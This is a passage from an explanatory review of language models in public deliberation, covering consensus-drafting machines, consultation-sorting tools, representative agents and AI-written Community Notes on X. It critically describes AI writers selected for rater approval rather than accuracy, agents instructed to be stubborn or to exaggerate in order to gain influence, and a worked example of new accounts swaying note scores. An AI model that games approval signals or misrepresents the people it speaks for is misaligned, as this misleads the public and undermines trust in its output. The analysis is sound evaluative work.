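They see the voting rule as an advantage, since anyone can inspect it and a community could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. An ordinary chatbot asked to summarise opinions has no such rule. But the rule governs only the final count. The reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English. The vote can also only choose among the 16 candidate statements, and nothing in the machine ensures that these cover the range of opinions. The developers propose letting participants see and correct the predictions about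 them. They leave open who should train and run such a system, although ownership by a large technology company is one of the critics' main worries.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system that would let participants trace each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it, and challenge clauses that misrepresent them. To check whether a contribution shaped a clause, the system would remove the contribution and generate the clause again. The paper also proposes comparing this design with human facilitators and with a system like the Habermas Machine, which it estimates would cost $11,000 to $15,000, but it reports no results.

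### Convergence on the model's wording

When members' views converge after reading the machine's statements, the members may be moving towards one another or towards what the model wrote. Palomo Hernández believes they are moving towards the model's text, because they never hear one another's arguments directly.

Tessler and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In the main experiments, groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further towards the majority. In the citizens' assembly, groups that saw more statements in favour of a position did not move significantly further towards supporting it. The estimated effect in the assembly was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Tessler and colleagues state in their summary that bias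 in the AI did not cause the shifts, but such a result cannot support a claim that strong.

Both checks also considered only which side a statement was on. If every statement about prisons had discussed them mainly in terms of cost, that framing could have changed people's views even if the statements were exactly in the middle. A stronger test would give randomly chosen groups statements from different drafting models and compare where their views ended up. Such influence matters more with a machine than with human mediators, because the biases of many different mediators partly cancel out, while one model working with thousands of groups would push them all the same way, whether its slant was accidental or introduced by an attacker.

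### A chatbot that leaves the drafting to people

Another design uses a model only to prepare people for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested it with 1,173 people in the United States, divided into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

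Participants read a short briefing and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot running on Google's Gemma 4. It was instructed to help them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was told not to argue for either side, praise their position or try to make them less extreme. Others answered similar questions in writing without help, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy in a text chat for ten minutes, with no AI present.

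| Preparation | Groups | Quality of discussion, compared with the video | People who changed their rating of the policy during preparation | Average change over the whole session, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 128 | 0.31 standard deviations higher | 30.1% | 0.73 |
| Written questions | 132 | no detectable difference | 23.0% | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 131 | – | 17.4% | 0.79 |

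The quality score combined seven features, including how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed at the start.

The same language model, Gemma, ran the chatbot and did the scoring. If it is biased towards the style of argument that the chatbot encourages, the scores exaggerate the benefit. Li and colleagues judged the scores reliable after comparing them with another model's and having people check 108 messages.

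The chatbot also had a small effect on attitudes towards opponents, which Sætra had found missing from the Habermas Machine study. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy with the other side than those who had answered the written questions. They also reported understanding the other side's reasons better than people in either of the other conditions did. Most of these differences faded after the discussion, which seems to have given everyone much of the same empathy and understanding.

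In the video groups, members' most extreme opinions moved 0.37 points closer together after ten minutes of ordinary chat. In the 2024 Habermas Machine study, people who only read one another's opinions did not converge. The two studies measured convergence differently, but the contrast suggests that reading was a weak substitute for conversation, and that the machine still needs to be tested against groups that talk.

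By the end of the session, people who had used the chatbot had changed their minds no more than the others, and in the same direction, which is some reassurance that it did not steer them. The model still supplied some of the words, because its instructions were to finish by summarising the person's view as a takeaway for the discussion. The design also doesn't produce a joint text, so a group that needs one would still have to write it or find a mediator.

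## Language models that summarise or represent the public

The Habermas Machine drafts one statement for a group of about five people. A government that asks the public about a new law may receive thousands of replies, and no single text could express them all. Some systems therefore reduce the replies to a few statements, or to a list of themes with a count for each. Others give every person an agent that argues on their behalf. The result always depends on how a model interprets what people wrote, and they may never get to check its interpretation.

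### Choosing a few statements fairly

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how to choose a fixed number of statements that represent a public in proportion to its views. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts from a short list of options, such as candidates. Here the options are all the statements anyone could write, which are too many for people to rate. Fish and colleagues therefore use a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular statement, and to write statements that a given number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible.

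Their fairness condition is called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are *n* people and *k* statements, and person *i* would give statement *α* the rating *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*α*). Each person is represented by one of the chosen statements, *ω*(*i*), and each statement represents *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. The choice is fair if people can be matched to statements in such a way that no group *S*, alternative statement *α* and rating *θ* meet all three of these conditions:

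- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*α*) ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*
- *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The choice of statements is unfair if, for example, some 20 people would all rate another statement at least 5 but would all rate the statements that represent them below 5.

This condition gives a small group limited protection. If exactly 20 people share a view, satisfying one of them is enough to meet it. Larger groups are better protected because any 20 of their members must include someone who is satisfied, so if 60 people share a view, at most 19 can be left dissatisfied.

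For 100 people and five statements, the selection procedure is as follows.

1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. The procedure adds this statement to the final set.
3. It matches the statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and removes them.
4. It repeats these steps until there are five statements.

Suppose the question is what schools should do about mobile phones. Of the 100 people, 62 want a ban, 23 want teachers to decide and 15 want no restrictions. Everyone would give top marks to a statement of their own position and low marks to the others.

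| Round | Want a ban | Want teachers to decide | Want no restrictions | Statement chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 23 | 15 | Ban phones |
| 2 | 42 | 23 | 15 | Ban phones |
| 3 | 22 | 23 | 15 | Ban phones |
| 4 | 2 | 23 | 15 | Let teachers decide |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 | Whatever all 20 dislike least |

In each of the first three rounds, two positions have at least 20 supporters, and the procedure could have picked either. The 15 people who want no restrictions are too few to be entitled to their own statement. They may get a vague compromise, because the last statement has to cover everyone who is left.

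Fish and colleagues proved that the procedure always meets the fairness condition if the model does both tasks perfectly. Suppose the condition failed, and 20 people who would all give some other statement at least a 5 were each assigned a statement they rate below 5. Consider the round that removed the first of them. All 20 were still present when it began, so the model could have written a statement that 20 people would rate at 5 or more. It must therefore have written one at least as good, which everyone removed in that round would rate at 5 or more. This contradicts the assumption that the first member of the group rated their assigned statement below 5.

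The first step is a problem for large populations because the model has to process everyone's views at once. If it could process only an eighth of them at a time, a procedure for 10,000 people and five statements would, in the worst case, need about 10<sup>72</sup> requests to guarantee fairness. This worst case arises only when preferences have almost no pattern. If they have some structure, for instance because people differ mainly along a few dimensions, the model can work from random samples. The required sample size rises steeply with the number of statements but does not depend on population size.

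### How well the statements represented people

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked 100 US residents to explain their views in writing and rate five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured their viewpoint. GPT-4o's predictions of ratings it had not seen were off by 0.93 points on average. The model was worse at finding people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering program for that and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

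Three of the five final statements clearly supported abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing everyone's answers. The researchers matched each statement to 20 people so that the average rating was as high as possible.

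| Result for the matched statement | Selection procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People giving a 5 or 6 | 84 | 78 |
| People giving less than a 3 | 1 | 3 |

The procedure's statements represented people very well, but so did those from the single prompt. Neither set broke the fairness condition when the researchers used the other set as the alternatives. Breaking it would have required a group of 20 people with a complaint, and the largest such group had five members for the procedure and nine for the single prompt. Since this check covered only five alternatives for each set, it cannot establish that either was fair.

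Fixing the number of statements also doesn't limit their length. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the fixed number with a word limit. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would misrepresent the group. Under the new condition, the majority's opinion gets nine-tenths of the words.

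Tests of this method used three sets of drug reviews, along with residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o scored how well each person's statement represented them, from 1 to 6. The last two columns show how often an alternative statement revealed a breach of the fairness condition.

| Data | Average score, new method | Average score, single prompt | Breaches, new method | Breaches, single prompt |
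|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

These gains are larger than those in the abortion pilot, but the evidence is weaker because no people rated the statements. GPT-4o both helped to choose the statements and scored them, using different prompts. The two sets of predictions were meant to capture the same preferences but were only weakly correlated, so at least one must be inaccurate. The alternatives also came from statements the new method had already considered, which probably made that method look fairer than it was.

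### Sorting responses to government consultations

The UK government uses a simpler approach in Consult, a tool for sorting responses to public consultations. Consult generates a list of themes for each question, and officials can change the list. A language model then labels every response with the themes it contains, and officials see how common each theme is.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They belong to the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. The consultation drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six officials divided the responses between them and corrected Consult's labels.

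The evaluation used the F1 score, which combines the share of Consult's labels that were right (precision) with the share of the right labels that it found (recall):

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

If Consult finds themes A and B, and the official decides on A, B and C, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and officials left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes for 62% of responses.

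The comparison is biased in Consult's favour because the officials saw its labels before choosing their own. They took a median of 23 seconds per response and may have let some doubtful labels stand. In a fair test, they would label the responses without seeing Consult's labels.

Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which matters most for policy. Themes moved by about one place on average, though some moved by four or five. Even in their example question, where themes moved least, the corrections changed which theme came first. Consult had found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277, but after the corrections A had 250 and B had 329.

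A ranking also cannot show whether a view is missing from the list. Consult could label such views "Other", but it did so only 47 times, while the officials used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the officials added it, they were replacing "No Reason Given", which Consult had wrongly applied to people who gave a reason. The officials used some of the 793 labels by mistake or to mark negative comments. They later felt that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of the missing themes, which suggests that many were lost when the list was shortened.

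The largest reported use came in 2025, when the Independent Water Commission (2025) asked for evidence on regulating water companies in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Its agreement with two groups of human reviewers, measured by F1 score, was 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the groups themselves.

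The government also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is misleading because Consult had to match only one of the two groups, so a tool that copied one group would have scored 100%.

Campaigns run by four organisations supplied 96% of the 50,114 responses. The theme counts therefore partly measure how well each campaign mobilised its supporters, whether or not any comments were mass-produced. The commission's experts individually read long submissions from bodies such as water companies and regulators, so an error in Consult's sorting would mostly have affected members of the public.

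Consult is not yet in general use. In September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* described tests on a small number of live consultations and a plan for wider release in 2027.

### Which views get lost

Model-written summaries seem to lose minority views more often than common ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two policy questions. Participants had said whether they thought their own opinion was a minority one. Every model represented the minority opinions less well, which the researchers think is partly because there were fewer of them.

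Any short summary leaves something out, and a human analyst might also omit a view that five people in 1,000 hold. The study shows that models favour common opinions, but not that they do so more than people would. Omitting rare views matters little if officials want to know which option is most popular. It matters more if they want to learn about unforeseen problems, because one comment from a patient injured by a procedure may be more useful than hundreds of general complaints.

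Models that write comments for the public lose even more of this kind of information. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones. In the real comments, businesses wrote mostly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal authority and trade unions about safety, so it took all these groups together to cover the full range of concerns. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but only 16% of people's. Claims based on personal experience almost disappeared from the model-written comments, making up 0.8% of the claims.

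### Agents that speak for individuals

Consult and generative social choice both work from what people have already written. An agent that represents one person can also respond to new arguments on that person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested such agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, published in November 2026. The researchers hope that agents could let people contribute to more discussions than they have time for, including technical ones and those involving confidential information.

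The agent first interviews its person about the topic. It then joins the other agents in a text discussion, where each sends one message per round. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on. In the main experiments, the agents had to divide a budget between four priorities. On privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

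Anthis and colleagues recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant went through three processes in random order, on different topics.

- In the direct process, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing invented people.
- In the agent process, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion instead.
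- In the single-model process, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone, also drawing on four mock interviews.

Participants were most satisfied with the direct process, which they rated 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the agent process and 6.1 for the single model. The researchers report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction that people lost when a single model replaced direct participation, but this figure comes from the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures. The table gives the advantage of each process over the single model, in standard deviations.

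| Measure | Agent process | Direct process | Share of the gap recovered by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Nobody in the study talked to another person. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among people, which they had to imagine.

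Inaccuracy does not seem to explain why people preferred to take part themselves. They generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately, and their answers about its accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction. Some complained of a loss of control, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Others, when speaking for themselves, found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

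Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should support deliberation without replacing the people in it. They hold that people change their minds, gain empathy and justify themselves to one another only if they take part. The 746-person study offers limited support for this. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points in the direct process and 13.9 in the agent process, a small but statistically significant difference. Part of both shifts may be inconsistency in how people answer the same question twice.

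### How instructions change an agent's influence

An agent can represent its person accurately and still have too much or too little influence. To study this, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, and randomly varied the instructions. They measured how close the final budget was to what each simulated person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*p*<sub>*j*</sub> − *g*<sub>*j*</sub>|

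where *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the percentage the person wanted for priority *j* and *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is the percentage in the group's budget. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence if they spoke later, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Logical arguments worked no better than personal stories. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. The study included so many discussions that even a small advantage could be statistically significant.

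Real participants might well learn to use such instructions. In the human study, people whose agents were less cooperative were more in favour of being represented by an agent. If everyone told their agent to be stubborn and long-winded, the advantage would largely disappear, but at first people who knew to do this would benefit. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the system this way. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak and letting it choose when, but they have not tested this.

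An agent may also drift during the discussion from the views of the person it represents. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave agents the beliefs of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and had the agents repeat the discussion. The agents reached more consensus than the people had. Some agents' accuracy rose from 11% to 85% during the discussion, because the model's own ability affected their answers despite the beliefs they had been assigned. This drift improved answers to the puzzle, but an agent that drifted in the same way on a political question would no longer represent the person whose views it was given.

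### Reporting disagreement as a result

Whether agents agree also depends on what they have to produce. Anthis and colleagues had first asked them to write rules in ordinary language for governing large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another, a trade-off that wording can easily hide. A system that looks for an agreed text may therefore find one even when its participants would divide a budget very differently.

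*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Policymakers enter a proposal or problem, which the system processes in three stages.

1. A model draws up a list of the people affected and creates an agent for each, with a demographic background and a set of values.
2. The agents make proposals and object to one another's. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it. The system records which arguments conflict and works out from this record whether any proposal has general support.
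3. The system reports the likely consequences of each position under several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

*EJAI* (2026) takes a similar approach to disputes over the environmental effects of data centres. It gives two simulated people the same evidence, has the second respond to the first, and sets out their exchange in a table. This keeps conflicts over values visible and leaves the public to judge them.

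These reports have their own weakness, because a model can invent a disagreement as easily as an agreement. KITA AI's agents differ because a model gave them different values, and their positions may not be the ones that divide the actual population. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues therefore warn against treating the output as a public consultation. They also note that the system cannot later recover a voice missing from its first stage. They describe a way to test the system on past policy debates but report no results.

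Generative social choice has firmer grounds for reporting disagreement, because its conflicting statements come from real people's views and the number of statements for each view reflects how common it is. Someone still has to make the decision. A ministry setting a budget needs one set of figures, and a list of positions lets officials pick the one they prefer. But they have to make that choice openly, whereas the drafting of a single agreed text can hide it.

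### Tracing and challenging what a model wrote

Zaghouani's two proposed safeguards, tracing a text back to the contributions behind it and letting people challenge it, could also apply to these systems.

Tracing a theme back to its responses would catch many of Consult's errors, including responses with the wrong label. The Scottish officials found three example responses per theme too few to judge whether the theme was sound, and the developers raised the number to ten. But responses that Consult has marked as giving no reason are not linked to any theme. To find these, someone has to start from the responses and check how Consult handled each one.

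Respondents are best placed to check the labels on their own responses, but in Scotland only officials made corrections. In May 2025, the UK government promised that officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses, but the Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response once they trusted the tool. At their median pace, experts could have checked about 3,400 answers in the 22 hours they spent on the water consultation, so they can have checked only a fraction of the total. Showing each respondent the labels on their own response would spread the work over thousands of people, although few might check them.

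Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a commercial product that records small-group conversations on participants' phones and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can correct its interpretation there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* proposes that each agent representing an individual return to that person for revision.

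Fish and colleagues suggest a more formal challenge, in which participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's. The model's set of statements would stand only if no participant's statement revealed a breach of the fairness condition. In a group of 100 with five statements, 20 dissatisfied people could then overturn the result by backing a single alternative. Smaller minorities, like the 15 people who wanted no restrictions on phones, could not do this and would need a different safeguard, such as an appendix listing every view the summary leaves out.

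Both safeguards are less useful against the unequal influence that Anthis and colleagues found. A participant could read the whole discussion, confirm that the agent had said nothing wrong, and still not notice that it had less influence because it was brief or spoke early. Detecting this requires repeating the discussion many times with the instructions and speaking order varied at random, which only the operator or an outside auditor could arrange.

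In KITA AI, a reader can trace an argument back to the agent that made it and to the values a model gave that agent. But because the stakeholders are simulated, no one can object to being misrepresented.

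## Community Notes written by AI

Community Notes is the social network X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions. AI programs began writing notes in September 2025, and by mid-2026 they were writing more than half of the notes that readers saw, though the ratings still come from people.

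### How the rating model works

A rater can call a note helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, set out the basic model, in which the rating that person *i* gives to note *j* is

*r*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *μ* + *α*<sub>*i*</sub> + *β*<sub>*j*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*i*</sub>*δ*<sub>*j*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*ij*</sub>

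- *μ* is the average level of all ratings.
- *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is the rater's generosity. Some people call most notes helpful and others hardly any.
- *β*<sub>*j*</sub> is the note's quality, meaning the support that generosity and viewpoint do not explain.
- *γ*<sub>*i*</sub>*δ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant. It is positive if they point the same way and negative if they do not.
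- *ε*<sub>*ij*</sub> is whatever remains.

A program assigns each rater a viewpoint by finding the values that best fit all the ratings together, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. In practice, these viewpoints closely match political leanings, even though nobody labels the raters as left or right.

Suppose a post claims that a city has banned petrol cars. Note A says that the mayor's enemies are lying again. Note B says that the council voted to study a ban and links to the minutes. The same 25 people rate both notes. Twenty have a viewpoint of 1 and five have −1. All have average generosity, and *μ* is 0.3.

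| Note | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Helpful ratings from the 5 | Share of all ratings | Slant *δ* | Quality *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

A simple vote would be a tie. For note A, the model predicts ratings of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the smaller, exactly matching the actual ratings. Most of the note's support therefore counts as slant. In the original design, a note needed a quality of at least 0.4 to appear, so readers would see only note B.

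The full calculation also pulls quality towards zero when there are few ratings. It subtracts *μ*, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term from each rating, then divides the sum of the results by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant were 2, note B would score 12.5/27, or 0.46. With only five ratings, four of them helpful, it would score 2.5/7, or 0.36, and stay hidden.

X has added many conditions to this formula. According to the ranking documentation from Community Notes (2025), a note faces a higher threshold if unexpectedly many raters mark it as incorrect. The documentation also describes running the same model on separate subsets of the ratings, such as those on a single topic. Community Notes holds every successful note back for at least 30 minutes, and for up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note will lose its status.

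### Admitting AI writers

X announced in July 2025 that it would admit AI writers and label their notes. The online publication Indicator reported that X added, "Humans still in charge". The first AI writer started on 2 September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who belong to the team that runs the system.

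Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. A new AI writer first submits practice notes that raters do not see. Of its latest 50, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Enough of them must also score well with a model that predicts from a note's text whether raters will find it helpful. X lets developers run drafts through an evaluation before submitting them. It still describes the arrangement as a pilot.

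How many notes an AI writer may then publish a day depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes with enough ratings. A writer with 15 helpful and 3 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 12% and may publish up to 110 notes a day. A writer with a hit rate of 20% may publish up to 500.

At first, AI writers could only write about posts for which users had requested a note. The most successful can now choose from about 24,000 posts a day, including posts that only one user has questioned, for example by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether they are true. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the admission process, 32 had published notes and 19 were still active.

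The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X itself. Miller and colleagues' team runs it under the same limits that apply to outsiders.

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and the program drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and draft up to three notes apiece. One version has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
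3. Other models pick the best drafts and reject any that raters would probably dislike or whose sources do not support them.
4. The program submits what is left, checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in its largest feed. It submitted notes on 8,981 of those posts, and raters found a note helpful on 946 of them.

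### How much AI writes

The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported in November 2025 that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since the start of September. Around then, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that readers saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026.

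Judging by the June figures, power is passing to the platform rather than to the "tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" that Indicator described. The Community Writer alone, which runs under several accounts, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that readers saw.

### How AI notes compare with human ones

Three studies measured how often notes reached readers. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, covers all AI writers in their first seven months. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same posts.

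| Study | Period | AI notes that readers saw | Human notes that readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons are biased in favor of AI, because AI writers choose among posts that users have already questioned. Also, only people can write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, and these made up 17.6% of human notes in the R Street Institute's data. This difference explains only a little of the gap, because even if none of those notes had appeared, the rate for the remaining human notes would be 10.8%.

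Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem, because it put AI notes at a disadvantage. Their AI writer could only write a note after enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the formula for note quality penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated quality using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes.

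Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The difference was only about 0.01 for right-leaning raters, and the main equation implies that people far to the right preferred human notes. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, which is true of the simple averages for all three groups, but the advantage was uneven. The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

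An attempt to combine human and AI writers has been less successful. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. De and colleagues found that revision made these notes more helpful, but readers saw only 1.8% of them. Each revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings again, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. In addition, 4.8% of suggestions were complaints about the use of AI.

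### Supernotes

Before X admitted AI writers, researchers tested whether a model could help notes that were not being shown to readers. For 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note reached readers. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, suspected that some notes were too partisan in tone and that others each contained only part of the relevant context.

For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes from different selections of the existing notes. A second model, trained on ratings from a set of 2.1 million, predicted how individual raters would respond to each candidate. The researchers drew a random jury of these simulated raters and fed their predicted ratings into the Community Notes formula. They discarded candidates that were biased, speculative or longer than 280 characters, or that added new links, then kept the highest-scoring one that remained.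 The Habermas Machine selects its drafts in a similar way.

On past posts, the simulated jury's favourite was also the real raters' favourite 70% of the time. In an experiment covering 100 posts, participants compared the Supernotes with the best existing notes without knowing which was which, and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, participants rated Supernotes as more helpful than ordinary model-written summaries of the same notes 61.5% of the time. Selecting for predicted agreement therefore helped, though combining the notes may account for much of the appeal. Because the participants were recruited for an experiment, the results do not show how often Supernotes would have passed the real vote.

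### Notes made to please raters

X responds to most worries about AI writers by saying that people still decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of them on the site. Miller and colleagues also stress that human ratings alone determine what appears.

But the formula has no term for truth. A false note that both camps find plausible would get a high quality score, just as a vague group statement can win everyone's vote. People may write such notes too, but the Community Writer selects for approval at almost every step, from the training of one of its Grok models to the deletion of unpopular notes, and X gives AI writers a larger quota if raters like their work. The more drafts a program screens for predicted approval, the more likely it is to find one that is persuasive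 for reasons other than accuracy.

Some checks do not depend on raters' approval. For instance, the Community Writer compares screenshots of a post with screenshots of the cited sources and rejects a note if they do not match. Raters can mark a note as incorrect, but they have to notice the mistake. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study dates from 2024, before AI writers existed. Higher ratings for AI notes cannot replace a new accuracy check, because a note that pleases raters more would get higher ratings whether or not it was true.

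Raters can also act together. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of the channel's claims. The note stopped being shown about a day later, though the timing does not prove that the appeal worked. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty other appeals like it.

The model is particularly vulnerable to new raters because it treats them as neutral until they have submitted enough ratings, so their praise raises a note's estimated quality instead of its estimated slant. In the example above, suppose 20 new accounts from the larger camp all rate note A helpful. Each contributes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the quality calculation, while each of the original 25 raters contributes 0.2. If the slant estimate stays the same, quality rises to (25 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.7)/45 = 0.42, and the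 partisan note passes. X's main model makes it harder for new accounts to have this effect by excluding raters without a record of recognising notes that appeal to both sides, but its separate models for individual topics do not exclude them.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, match the estimated quality of notes. In tests on 45 million ratings, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, and simulated attacks changed the scores much less. However, the quality estimates come from ratings, so if a mistake were widespread, the method would give the most weight to the people who made it.

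### The raters' time

A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. Among notes without a verdict, 54% have fewer, so a large number of AI notes could leave raters with too little attention for the others.

So far, AI-written notes have taken up relatively little of raters' attention. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes received 304 ratings for each one that became visible, compared with 908 for human notes. The Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings in June 2026.

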